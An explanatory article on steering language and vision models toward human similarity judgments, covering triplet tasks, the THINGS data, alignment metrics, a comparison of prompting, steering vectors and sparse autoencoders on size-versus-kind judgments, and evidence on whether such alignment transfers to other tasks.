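# Does steering a model toward human representations carry over to other tasks?

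## What does it mean to steer a model toward human representations?

Steering a model toward human representations means changing an artificial neural network, such as a language model or an image classifier, so that it treats things as similar when people do. Some cognitive scientists do this to get a better model of the human mind. Machine-learning researchers mostly do it because a network organised more like a person's mind might learn new tasks from fewer examples. Both groups usually test the changed network on more human judgments of the same kind that guided the change. A model can pass that test without resembling people on other tasks, and it can lose abilities that the test doesn't measure.

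### Representations and similarity structure

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers called activations. That list is the model's representation of the input. A list of a thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional space, so researchers can measure how near the point for "orange" is to the point for "pumpkin". They often use cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two lists. It is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The pattern of which items are near which is called the similarity structure.

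Cognitive scientists can't read out a person's representations directly, so they tend to treat people as black boxes and work backwards from their behaviour. A model's activations and a person's neurons share no coordinates, but we can compare their similarity structures, meaning which things each represents as more alike. For example, we can ask both whether an orange is more like a pumpkin or a baseball. Representational alignment is the degree to which the two structures agree. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys how cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning use the idea, and sorts the work by its aim. Some researchers only measure alignment, some map two systems into a shared space to compare them directly, and some change one system to bring it closer to the other, which is what steering does.

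### The triplet task

A triplet task measures people's similarity structure by asking them to compare things rather than rate pairs on a scale, where one person's 5 may be another's 6. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), a study that puts such questions to language models, also distinguishes absolute scores for pairs from relative judgments of candidate words beside an anchor word.

In one of the task's two forms, the participant sees a reference item and picks whichever of two options is more similar to it. If the reference is "orange" and the options are "baseball" and "pumpkin", someone judging by size should pick the baseball, and someone judging by kind should pick the pumpkin. Either answer is defensible without an instruction, so *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) could use size and kind as two targets for steering language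 models.

The other form has no reference. The participant sees three items and picks the odd one out, which amounts to picking the most similar pair. *VICE* (2022), a method for extracting concepts from such choices, illustrates this with a suit, a flamingo and a car. The third item always affects how similar the other two seem. A suit and a car have little in common, but they seem more alike next to a flamingo. An odd-one-out answer also gives slightly more information than a reference answer, because it shows that one pair is more similar than both of the others instead of just one.

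With enough answers of either form, an algorithm can place the items on a map. It assumes that the chance of someone judging item *i* closer to *j* than to *k* depends on the difference between the two squared distances on the map, and is 50% when the distances are equal. It then adjusts the positions until the map fits the recorded answers as well as possible. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), 3,600 human judgments on 30 words were enough for a three-dimensional map. The map correctly predicted 75% of the answers held back from the fitting, which is about how often two participants agreed with each other. The procedure can use words alone, so a language model can take the same test.

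### The THINGS data

Much of the work on vision models draws on a single collection. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people, who saw photographs of 1,854 everyday objects, three at a time. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports that the participants came through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and that those who gave their age averaged about 37. The human data in these experiments therefore comes mostly from online workers looking at things with common American English names.

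Covering every possible triplet of 1,854 objects would take 1.06 billion judgments, and the collection contains less than half a percent of them. That sample still seems to be large enough. Hebart and colleagues found that a model with 66 dimensions, for properties such as being plant-related or being a dessert, predicts about 64% of choices. They expect more data to improve prediction only slightly.

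A figure of 64% is close to the best possible, because people disagree about which object in a triplet is the odd one out. Almost anyone would discard the candelabra from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people may disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. Hebart and colleagues estimate that the best score any predictor could reach across participants is about 68%, while random guessing gets a third. A vision model that matches people on half of the triplets has therefore covered roughly half the distance from chance to the ceiling. When the same person sees a triplet again, they repeat their answer about 86% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, but the gap between 68% and 86% suggests that a good part of the disagreement reflects real differences between individuals. A model steered on the pooled answers moves toward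 an average that may not match any actual participant.

### Three scores for alignment

Odd-one-out accuracy is the simplest measure. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the share of image triplets on which the model's odd one out matches the human choice. The model's odd one out is the image left after removing the two whose representations have the highest cosine similarity.

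A toy model represents each object with two numbers. The first is positive for plants and negative for man-made things, and the second is positive for big things and negative for small ones. Orange is (2, −1), pumpkin is (2, 1) and baseball is (−2, −1). Multiplying the entries for orange and pumpkin and adding the products gives 4 − 1 = 3. Both lists have length √5, so their cosine is 3/5, or 0.6. The same calculation gives −0.6 for orange and baseball. If the first number shrinks to a quarter of its size for every object, orange becomes (0.5, −1), and its cosine becomes −0.6 with pumpkin and 0.6 with baseball.

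| Pair | Cosine in the original model | Cosine after shrinking "kind" |
|---|---|---|
| orange and pumpkin | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| orange and baseball | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| baseball and pumpkin | −1 | −1 |

After the change, the model's odd one out is no longer the baseball, which a person grouping by kind would choose, but the pumpkin, which a person grouping by size would choose.

Representational similarity analysis fills one table with the model's similarity for every pair of items and another with people's, then correlates the entries. For 144 images, each table covers 10,296 pairs. Muttenthaler and colleagues use a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs in the two tables. The rank correlation between the two columns above is 0.5, because both versions put baseball and pumpkin last but order the other two pairs differently. So two models can disagree on the only triplet question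 available and still correlate moderately.

The third score, Procrustes fit, compares two maps of the same items, for example one drawn from people's triplet answers and one from a language model's. One map may be rotated or shifted relative to the other for no meaningful reason, so the method first rotates, shifts and rescales the model's map until it lies as close as possible to the human one. Studdiford and colleagues then compute

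R² = 1 − (squared distances left over after fitting) / (squared distances within the human map).

A value of 1 means that the maps coincide, and 0 means that the fitted map does no better than placing every item at the centre of the human map. Because the fitting removes every difference it can, Studdiford and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound on the real correspondence.

These scores are insensitive to different kinds of mismatch, so they can disagree. The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues gives the hypothetical example of one network that devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another that does the reverse. A regression from one network to the other would rate them as identical, while representational similarity analysis would rate them as very different. The scores also use different data. Odd-one-out accuracy, as defined above, is computed directly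 from activations, but a map drawn from a language model's answers describes its behaviour, and different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. The survey compares this to quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by quite different steps.

### Four ways to steer

The easiest way to steer a language model is with a prompt. A researcher can tell the model to choose the item most similar in size, or show it several examples in which the answer was chosen by size. The added words change the activations that later words produce, but they don't change the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

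An activation edit changes the model's internal activations as it runs, rather than giving it an instruction. In one common version, the researcher runs the model on triplets answered by size, then on triplets answered by kind, and records the activations at one layer each time. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives a steering vector. Adding that vector to the activations while the model reads a neutral question should shift its answer toward size. Other versions overwrite the activations entirely, or strengthen a single feature that a helper network has identified in them.

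The third way leaves the network frozen and attaches a linear transform, a matrix *W* that multiplies each finished representation. Shrinking "kind" to a quarter in the toy model was exactly such a transform. Muttenthaler and colleagues do not choose *W* by hand but learn it from the THINGS choices. They let *S* stand for the entry-by-entry product of two transformed representations, summed, and take the probability that people pair items *a* and *b* out of *a*, *b* and *c* to be

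exp(*S*<sub>ab</sub>) / (exp(*S*<sub>ab</sub>) + exp(*S*<sub>ac</sub>) + exp(*S*<sub>bc</sub>)).

The procedure adjusts *W* to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that keeps the matrix entries small. In the toy model, shrinking "kind" raises the probability of pairing orange with baseball from under 1% to about 74%. The same matrix acts on every object the model represents, including those no participant judged.

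Fine-tuning changes the model most, because it continues training the network and so requires access to its weights. It is flexible enough to fit the training data easily. In their survey, Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that in spaces with many dimensions, some nonlinear function can probably map almost any structure onto any other. They therefore want a test on human data kept out of the training, together with either a small number of training examples or a limit on how much the weights may change.

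Studdiford and colleagues use "steering" only for prompts and activation edits, which act while the model runs, and treat fine-tuning as an alternative. The broader sense of the word, which includes fine-tuning, is more useful for asking how pushing a model toward human judgments affects the rest of it.

### Similar representations and shared values

In AI research, "alignment" can also mean value alignment, the degree to which a model's aims and behavior fit what people want. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but a model could group fruit with fruit and balls with balls exactly as people do and still give its users dangerous advice. In their survey, Muttenthaler and colleagues state that aligned representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned outputs. They still see reason for hope, because the representations a system starts from constrain what it will learn to do.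 They also name two risks. A model with more human-like representations may produce output that is harder to tell from a person's, and whoever aligns the model has to decide which people to align it to.

### Four distances of transfer

Steering transfers when it improves a model's results on a test that wasn't used to fit the steering or to score it originally. The improvement is stronger evidence that the effect is general when the new test differs more from the original one.

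1. The nearest test uses new items in the same task. Muttenthaler and colleagues split the THINGS objects into two sets with no overlap, learned the transform on one and scored it on the other. The transformed models agreed with people more often on the unseen objects, so the transform had not merely memorised particular images.

2. Next come other similarity judgments. In a multi-arrangement task, people drag images around a screen until the distances look right to them. The transform learned from THINGS also brought models closer to people on two datasets of this kind, one with 118 images and one with 144, each from 20 participants. The images, the people and the procedure had all changed, though the question was still how alike things are.

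3. Further off lie other measures of human-likeness, for instance whether an image classifier makes the mistakes that people make, or whether its activations help to predict recordings from the brain. Nothing in a triplet answer mentions either one.

4. Furthest are abilities and conduct with no direct link to similarity judgments, such as learning a new category from a handful of labelled pictures, or refusing a harmful request. At this distance the change can do damage as easily as good. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, found that a transform fitted to human choices alone made vision models worse at learning from few examples and at spotting anomalous images.

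## What happened when language models were steered to judge similarity by size or by kind?

Studdiford and colleagues steered three open language models to judge round objects by size or by kind, and compared their answers with those of people given similar instructions. Prompting worked better than any of the methods that edited activations. But when the target was size, only the largest model matched people's judgments more closely when prompted than when asked a neutral question. Prompting made almost no difference to one of the other models and made the third match people less closely.

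The models and the people did the same task with the same objects, so the experiment tests whether steering produces human-like judgements on that task, not whether the effect carries over to others. The result still matters for transfer, because if steering fails on the task it targets, there is little reason to expect human-like behaviour elsewhere.

### How people switch between size and kind

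The human answers come from *An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control* (*Psychological Review*, 2024), in which Giallanza, Campbell and colleagues study how people use the same knowledge for different purposes. For example, someone helping a friend move house will group the piano with the couch, because both take two people to carry, but at a jam session will group it with the guitar.

To study this switch, Giallanza and colleagues took the names of 46 roughly spherical objects, 25 man-made and 21 fruits or vegetables, and looked up the average diameter of each. The two groups covered roughly the same range of sizes, so an object's group was little help in predicting its size. One set of online workers chose which of two options was more similar in size to a reference object, and another set chose which was "a more similar kind of thing". For example, if the reference is a softball and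 the options are an apple and a golf ball, the apple is more similar in size and the golf ball is more similar in kind. The researchers excluded seven people who averaged under a second per answer, which left 36 participants per instruction, with 3,590 judgments of kind and 3,580 of size. There are 45,540 possible triplets with one object as the reference, so each set of judgments covers at most 8% of them.

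They then drew a two-dimensional map from each set of answers and tested how well an object's position along the map's direction of greatest spread tracked its size and kind. Position correlates with true diameter (on a logarithmic scale) at 0.95 in the size map and still at 0.6 in the kind map. For kind, they used AUC, the probability that position puts a random plant and a random man-made object in the right order, so guessing gets 0.5. The kind map scores 0.96 and the size map 0.76.

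When people judge similarity by size, the kind of thing they are looking at still affects their judgments. The instruction stretches the size dimension and shrinks the kind dimension, but doesn't remove it. To match the human size map, a steered model therefore has to keep some information about kind, even though its instructions never mention it.

Giallanza and colleagues had predicted this result from a small neural network they trained to answer 36 types of question about 350 objects. One of its layers combines the object with the question. When the question was about size, that layer still separated living from non-living things with an AUC of 0.76.

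The network also suggests a problem for steering vectors. In that layer, the direction from small to large was different for animals and for musical instruments. Large animals in the training data tended to be dangerous, while large instruments tended to belong in an orchestra, and the network's representation of size included these associations. The average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between size directions was 0.46 across the two domains and 0.28 within a domain. When Giallanza and colleagues trained the network on data where size correlated with nothing else, the difference between domains was no longer reliable. If large language models encode size in a similar way, any single "size" vector will work better for some objects than for others. This is speculative because language models learn from very different data.

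### How each method was applied

The three models were Google's Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-2 27B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. Studdiford and colleagues collected answers to roughly 2,500 triplets per method.

**Prompts.** The simplest prompt told the model to choose the item most similar to the first "in terms of size", or of kind, and to reply only with its name. The triplet followed in a compact notation, such as "softball + apple OR softball + golf ball?", and then "softball +" for the model to complete. A longer version added answered triplets as examples. Studdiford and colleagues varied the number of examples for kind in Gemma-2 9B and found no significant effect on accuracy or alignment. They tested this only for kind, which the model already favoured without steering, so examples may matter more for size.

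The activation edits used no written instruction. They acted on the final plus sign, the last thing the model reads before it answers. At that position, the model keeps a running total of activations called the residual stream, a list of numbers written here as *r*. Each layer reads from it and adds to it.

**Task vectors** replace *r* entirely. The researchers ran the model on 14 triplets answered by size, followed by an unanswered one, and recorded the activations at the last plus sign. They then gave the model a single new triplet and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones:

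*r* → *r*<sub>size</sub>

The new prompt contains no examples, so the model can only get the rule from the copied numbers. Those numbers may also include what the model computed about the old unanswered triplet, which is irrelevant to the new one.

**Difference-in-means** keeps the original activations and adds a steering vector, taken here from one prompt answered by size and another answered by kind:

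*r* → *r* + (*r*<sub>size</sub> − *r*<sub>kind</sub>)

The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two prompts share, such as the notation, and leave only the difference in the rule. In *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) average over 72 examples on each side, which also removes accidental differences between the examples, then try 14 strengths and keep the best. Studdiford and colleagues also describe the method as an average, but the formula in their appendix subtracts a single pair of activations and has no adjustable strength. Their vectors may therefore be noisier than they need to be.

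For both of these methods, they tried every layer on 200 pairs of prompts, then used the layer with the highest accuracy for another 2,400 pairs. They did not choose the layer for its fit to human maps, so another layer might have fitted those maps better.

**Sparse autoencoders** are separate networks meant to split a model's activations into recognisable parts. An encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from the non-zero entries. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the number of non-zero entries. Each entry is called a feature, and the decoder adds a fixed direction *f* for each one, scaled by its strength. Ideally, a feature corresponds to one concept, so adding its direction to the activations makes the model act as if that concept were present.

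For each dimension, Studdiford and colleagues ran 20 prompts, picked the feature with the highest average activation and added 50 times its direction:

*r* → *r* + 50*f*

They chose 50 by testing several values on 250 prompts, and used it for both size and kind. The choice of feature is the weaker part of this procedure, because the most active feature in a prompt about size may have nothing to do with size. It could respond to lists or plus signs, and so be just as active in a prompt about kind.

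They applied this method at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, which they describe as the only layer of that model available in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders. But Wu and colleagues used Gemma Scope autoencoders at both layer 20 and layer 31 of the same model. They also note that the collection covers Gemma-2 27B but has no public list of the concepts that model's features represent. Choosing a feature by its activation doesn't require such a list, so the experiment could have covered more layers and a larger model.

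### Accuracy and alignment

The prompt-based methods were more accurate than the activation edits. Accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model gives the right answer for the chosen dimension, such as matching the softball with the apple when the dimension is size.

Alignment measures how closely the whole pattern of a model's answers matches people's. The researchers built a map from each model's answers and computed the Procrustes fit between its first two dimensions and the human map for size or for kind.

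A model can be very accurate and still fit the human size map poorly. Suppose it judged purely by size and never made a mistake. Its map would be roughly a line from the smallest object to the largest. The fitting procedure could align this line with the longest axis of the human map, but it couldn't reproduce any of the spread in other directions. If the longest axis accounted for 70% of the squared distances in the human map, this model would get a fit of at most 0.70.

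A fit can also look good without any steering, because the human maps for size and kind overlap and the model may already resemble one of them. The useful comparison is therefore with the same model under a neutral prompt:

| Model | Kind, neutral prompt | Kind, prompted | Kind, difference-in-means | Size, neutral prompt | Size, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.724 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.495 | 0.633 |
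| Gemma-2 9B | 0.708 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.553 | 0.536 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.793 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.570 | 0.337 |

Without steering, all three models lean toward kind, as Studdiford and colleagues conclude. In the neutral columns, each model fits the human kind map better than the human size map, by 0.16 to 0.23. People might lean toward kind too, but Giallanza and colleagues had no group that judged these objects without an instruction, so it isn't clear whether the models differ from people in this.

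Prompting for kind raised the fit to the kind map by about 0.10 in Gemma-2 27B and 0.05 in Gemma-2 9B. Qwen-2.5 scored 0.79 with the prompt, but the neutral column shows that it scored just as well without steering, so prompting doesn't explain its high score. Difference-in-means lowered the fit in every model, by 0.06, 0.19 and 0.53 in the order of the table.

The results for size were more mixed. Prompting, the most accurate family of steering methods, raised the fit to people's answers by 0.14 in Gemma-2 27B but lowered it by 0.02 in Gemma-2 9B and by 0.23 in Qwen-2.5, even though the prompt named size.

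I calculated these differences from the values that Studdiford and colleagues report, and the researchers did not test them for significance. Each map also depends on which triplets the model received, so I would put no weight on a change of 0.02 and not much on one of 0.05. The drops of 0.23 and 0.53 are harder to explain by sampling.

Qwen probably did badly on size because it didn't organise the objects well by size, not because it followed the instruction too strictly and ignored kind. A model that arranged the objects on a line by log diameter would get a fit of at least about 0.45, and Qwen's was 0.337. The threshold is 0.95² × 0.5, because position on the longest axis of the human size map correlates with log diameter at 0.95, and the longest axis of a two-dimensional map accounts for at least half of the squared distances. This calculation assumes that Studdiford and colleagues used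 a human map much like the one Giallanza and colleagues drew. A model that compared diameters in centimetres rather than in proportion could also score lower.

Some of the damage from difference-in-means may come from the prompt format rather than the vector. The neutral prompt included an instruction to choose the most similar item, but the models with edited activations received only the bare triplet and had to infer the task from the plus signs and the "OR". The missing instruction could explain part of Qwen's fall from 0.793 to 0.26. Running the bare triplets with no vector would separate the two effects.

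The comparison between neutral prompts and size or kind prompts is cleaner because they all share a template. The exact wording of the neutral prompt is slightly unclear, though, because the appendix lists "neutral" as one of the words that fill the same slot as "size" and "kind". If the researchers did this literally, they asked the model which item was most similar "in terms of neutral", which is an odd question to use as a baseline.

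### Why prompts win

Wu and colleagues had already found that prompts beat activation edits on a very different task. They tried to make Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their replies to ordinary requests. They tested 500 concepts at each of four model layers. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it addressed the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any rating, such as for ignoring the request, makes the overall score zero.

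Prompting averaged 0.894 on this score. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights, averaged 0.615. Difference-in-means scored 0.239 and sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. With every method, strengthening the edit to bring out the concept lowered the rating for how well the model addressed the request.

The low score for difference-in-means is surprising, because the same vectors were among the best tools for detecting whether a text contained a concept, with an AUC of 0.942. Evidently a direction can be good for detecting a concept but poor for steering a model toward it. So a model may still represent size or kind even if adding a particular steering vector doesn't make it use that representation.

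In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that Wu and colleagues were unfair to sparse autoencoders. They looked for features whose activity matched the topic tags users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, autoencoders came close to the LoRA score in Gemma-2 9B but still did worse than prompting.

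I think this rebuttal is partly right. It shows that the choice of features matters a lot, so the autoencoder result for size and kind looks like especially weak evidence against the method. But the LoRA score comes from the original list of concepts, while the new features had simpler labels such as "baseball". Prompting also scored higher with the simpler labels, so some of the improvement probably comes from an easier test. Having labelled examples also doesn't guarantee a better choice of features. When Wu and colleagues used their own training examples to select features, the score was 0.157, slightly below the 0.165 they got without them.

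Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompts succeed because developers train these models to follow instructions. "Judge by size" is a familiar type of request, while a vector added to the residual stream puts the model in a state it may never have reached in training. They call feature steering "controlled damage". On this view, the ranking of methods reflects how developers train chat models as much as how the models represent size.

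### What the experiment leaves open

Studdiford and colleagues tested the steered models only on triplets. They did not ask the models to estimate diameters, sort the objects into groups or rate pairs, so we don't know whether a model prompted to judge by size would become more human-like on a slightly different question about the same objects. They also did not test any unrelated ability, such as arithmetic or answering factual questions. The lower ratings for addressing the request in AxBench are a good reason to expect strong activation edits to damage such abilities somewhat, but we can't tell from those ratings how much damage these particular vectors would do.

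The edits apply to one plus sign at the end of a fixed notation, and most other tasks have no such symbol. To test whether the steering carries over to those tasks, researchers would first have to decide where in a new prompt to add the vector. A poor result could then come from that decision rather than from a failure to transfer. Prompts are easier to carry over because the same instruction can precede almost any question.

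The experiment also did not test fine-tuning, which could affect every later answer, for better or worse. Nor did it test models with more than 27 billion weights. The largest model was the only one that prompting brought closer to people's judgments of similarity by size. This might mean that bigger models follow such instructions in a more human way, but with three models from two families, it might equally be chance.

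## Why might matching people on one task help on another?

The size-and-kind experiment didn't test its models on a second task, so the case for transfer has to come from elsewhere. The argument is that people's similarity judgments reflect how things actually cluster. People group a lemon with a lime rather than with a tennis ball, and the two fruits also share seeds, sourness and a tendency to go mouldy, though nobody had to consider these properties to group them. A model that groups things the same way could guess such properties from very few examples. However, "similar" means different things in different tasks, so a model that matches people on one task may have the wrong kind of similarity for the next.

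### Learning from a teacher with a different map

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, express the first idea mathematically. Few-shot learning means learning a new category from a handful of examples. They imagine a teacher who can see a new object and a student who can't. The teacher may only answer questions such as "is it closer to the cat or to the chair?", and each answer rules out part of the student's map of the objects. If both have the same map, the number of answers the student needs to locate the new object grows with *d* log *n*, where *n* is the number of objects they both know and *d* is the number of dimensions of the map.

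If the maps differ, some of the teacher's answers will be false on the student's map. Let ε be the share of triplets on which the two disagree. The student is then like someone on a bad telephone line that flips each yes or no with probability ε. Information theory gives the amount that each answer is still worth, in bits:

*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The student now needs at least 1/*C* times as many answers:

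| Triplets on which student and teacher agree | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 1.9 |
| 75% | 5.3 |
| 60% | 34 |
| 50% | no number is enough |
| 25% | 5.3 |
| 10% | 1.9 |

Below 50%, the answers become useful again because a student who knows that most of them are wrong can reverse them all. Learning speed is therefore predicted to follow a U-shape, with fast learning when alignment is very high or very low and slow learning in between. The argument extends to ordinary training because a category label also carries information about what an object is near, so a student who needs fewer triplets should also need fewer labelled examples.

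The formula assumes that every triplet is equally likely to be flipped, but real models' errors are less evenly spread. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models represent food and animals well but do worse on objects connected with sport or royalty. Such a model would presumably learn a new animal quickly and a new piece of sports equipment slowly, whatever its average alignment. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also point out that human representations may not help with protein folding or drug design, where a model should match the underlying physics instead.

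### The U-shape in 491 vision models

To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths took 491 existing image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured alignment against more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They measured few-shot learning on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, using 1 to 80 examples per category. The five most aligned models learned far better than the five closest to average alignment, and the five least aligned also tended to beat the average ones.

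The same pattern appeared on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that fool most classifiers. When the researchers measured alignment by correlating pairwise similarities, the five most aligned models got 60% right, the five least aligned 31% and the middle five 10%. When they used triplet agreement instead, the gaps were smaller, with scores of 45%, 30% and 18% in the same order.

Those gaps overstate the effect, since a better classifier tends to do better on all such tests. The researchers therefore controlled for ImageNet accuracy and correlated each model's results with its squared distance from average alignment. On ImageNet-A and two sets of sketches and artistic renditions, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.24, or 2% to 6% of the variation between models. The link with few-shot learning was stronger, and alignment predicted about 20% of the variation when models had one example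 per category. The association was weaker for pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which look least like the images in the similarity judgments.

The right-hand side of the U fits the theory well, but the left-hand side is harder to explain. In the calculation, learning improves again only when a model disagrees with people on more than half of the triplets, which is worse than chance. A classifier trained on human labels is unlikely to disagree with people that often. The statistical test also puts the bottom of the U at the average model, wherever that falls, rather than at 50% agreement.

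A more mundane possibility is that a few model families account for the good few-shot learning at low alignment. Every BEiT model, for example, had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. Models within many other families also cluster together, so the 491 models provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

### Language models and brain scans

Correlations among language models are also evidence for transfer. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave 77 open models 35,000 triplet questions each about 128 objects from THINGS. They built a 30-dimensional map from each model's answers and computed its Procrustes fit to the human map. The fit correlated at 0.74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and at 0.71 with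 scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The correlation was only 0.36 for MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about a story.

These benchmarks don't measure agreement with human similarity judgments, so this is the kind of association between distant tasks that transfer would produce. But the models differed in many other ways. Larger models fit the human map better (*r* = 0.45), although size explained nothing extra in a regression that included all the ingredients. The strongest predictor in that regression was instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. Wider layers and the ability to handle longer texts were also associated with a better fit. Training on images as well as text was associated with a worse fit, but few models in the sample were trained this way.

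Instruction-tuned models probably lead partly because of how the test works. The maps came from the models' answers, and each model had to reply with only the name of an item. A model without instruction tuning might represent lions and banjos much as people do and still answer badly. Consistent with this, the fit correlated at 0.68 with scores on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions.

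More capable models are also not always more human-like. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reportedly scores 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, yet some open models with much lower scores fit the human map better. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers and can't answer questions, also fit notably well.

In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared vision models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. They fitted a regression to predict the activity at each point in the brain from a model's activations, then scored its predictions on new photographs. Models that predicted brain activity better were also more accurate on ImageNet, and their representations were closer to those of the most accurate model.

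The researchers explain all three results by local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a point's nearest neighbours spread out. If *T*<sub>j</sub> is the distance to the *j*-th nearest neighbour, they estimate the dimension around a point as

*m* = 1 / (average of log(*T*<sub>K</sub> / *T*<sub>j</sub>) over *j* = 1, …, *K* − 1).

In a space with many dimensions, most of the *K* neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one. The ratios are then close to 1, so their logarithms are close to 0 and *m* is large. Models with a lower *m* did better on all three measures, and larger models with more training data tended to have a lower *m*.

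If this explanation is right, it gives little support to steering. Compact neighbourhoods would make a model both brain-like and accurate, so making it more brain-like in some other way might not make it more accurate. But the evidence for this explanation is itself correlational, so local dimension could be another by-product of good training.

### Better classifiers that don't match people better

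Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no correlation between a vision model's ImageNet accuracy and its agreement with people on THINGS triplets (*r* = 0.099). Larger ImageNet models were more accurate but did not consistently agree more with people. Networks with different architectures but the same training objective varied a lot in accuracy but hardly at all in agreement. Agreement varied substantially among networks with the same architecture but different objectives.

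Models trained on captioned pictures, or on very large and varied collections, also matched people better than ImageNet models did, at least after a linear transform. But collections of 400 million to 6.6 billion images gave similar results, so the researchers doubt that more data alone will close the remaining gap.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths think their U-shape can reconcile such findings with a benefit from alignment, because a straight line fitted to both sides of a U can be nearly flat. The U-shape can't easily explain a comparison Muttenthaler and colleagues made between layers of the same network, where training data, architecture and size were identical. In classifiers trained with the standard objective, the final layer, which holds the scores for the ImageNet categories, agreed with people more than the layer below it, but it was no more useful for learning new classification tasks.

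Some training choices that improve classification seem to reduce alignment. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tested a common type of image model on 25 photographs, each with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They checked whether distortions that people rated as more noticeable also moved the model's representation further. Larger models matched people less well, as did models that had seen each training image more often and models trained with stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

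One might expect this from a good classifier. It should recognise a blurred dog as a dog, so blurring the photograph should barely change the classifier's representation of it. The people in this test were judging how visible the blur was, but they would have ignored it too if asked to name the animal. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether better classifiers group objects less like people do.

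### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought this dependence on the question made similarity almost useless as an explanation. In his 1970 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, he gives the example of baggage at an airport. A spectator may notice the shape and colour of the suitcases, but the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about their destination. Which suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when.

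Any two things share as many properties as we care to list, so we can't measure their similarity by counting shared properties. An orange and an aircraft carrier both weigh more than one gram, more than two grams, and so on. For Goodman, "is similar to" therefore "functions as little more than a blank to be filled". Once we fill in the blank by saying that two suitcases have the same weight, calling them similar adds nothing. On this view, a model can be aligned only with the properties that mattered in a particular task, not with human similarity in general.

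Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that the relevant properties can change even when the question stays the same. He asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky proposed that people sort the countries into groups and give more weight to whatever distinguishes those groups. With Poland present, the natural division was between communist and non-communist countries, which put Austria with Sweden, but with Norway present it was geographic, which put Austria with Hungary.

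The effect in this example is smaller than it looks. Norway was chosen by 26% of people, many of whom would probably otherwise have picked Sweden. Sweden and Norway together got 40%, compared with 49% for Sweden alone in the first version. The difference is 9 percentage points, or about three of the 35 people in each group.

Evers and Lakens (2014) repeated the research in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* and found an average effect of 4.75%. When they ruled out this kind of vote-splitting, the effect was only 0.41% and not statistically significant. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed on its *Features of similarity* page.

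Goodman's point doesn't depend on this effect. Telling people which respect to compare things in changes their answers much more reliably, as the human maps for size and kind showed. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) cites another case, in which people found a snake and a raccoon much more alike when the context was pets.

Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is flexible but deny that it is arbitrary. They argue that the context and the process of comparison determine which properties count, in ways that psychologists can study and predict. They also think Goodman overlooks how people combine properties. If two things are alike in only one stated respect, knowing about one tells us little about the other. Everyday similarity judgments usually combine many properties, so they help people guess what else two things have in common. Someone who meets an unfamiliar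 snake that looks like a rattlesnake has good reason to keep away.

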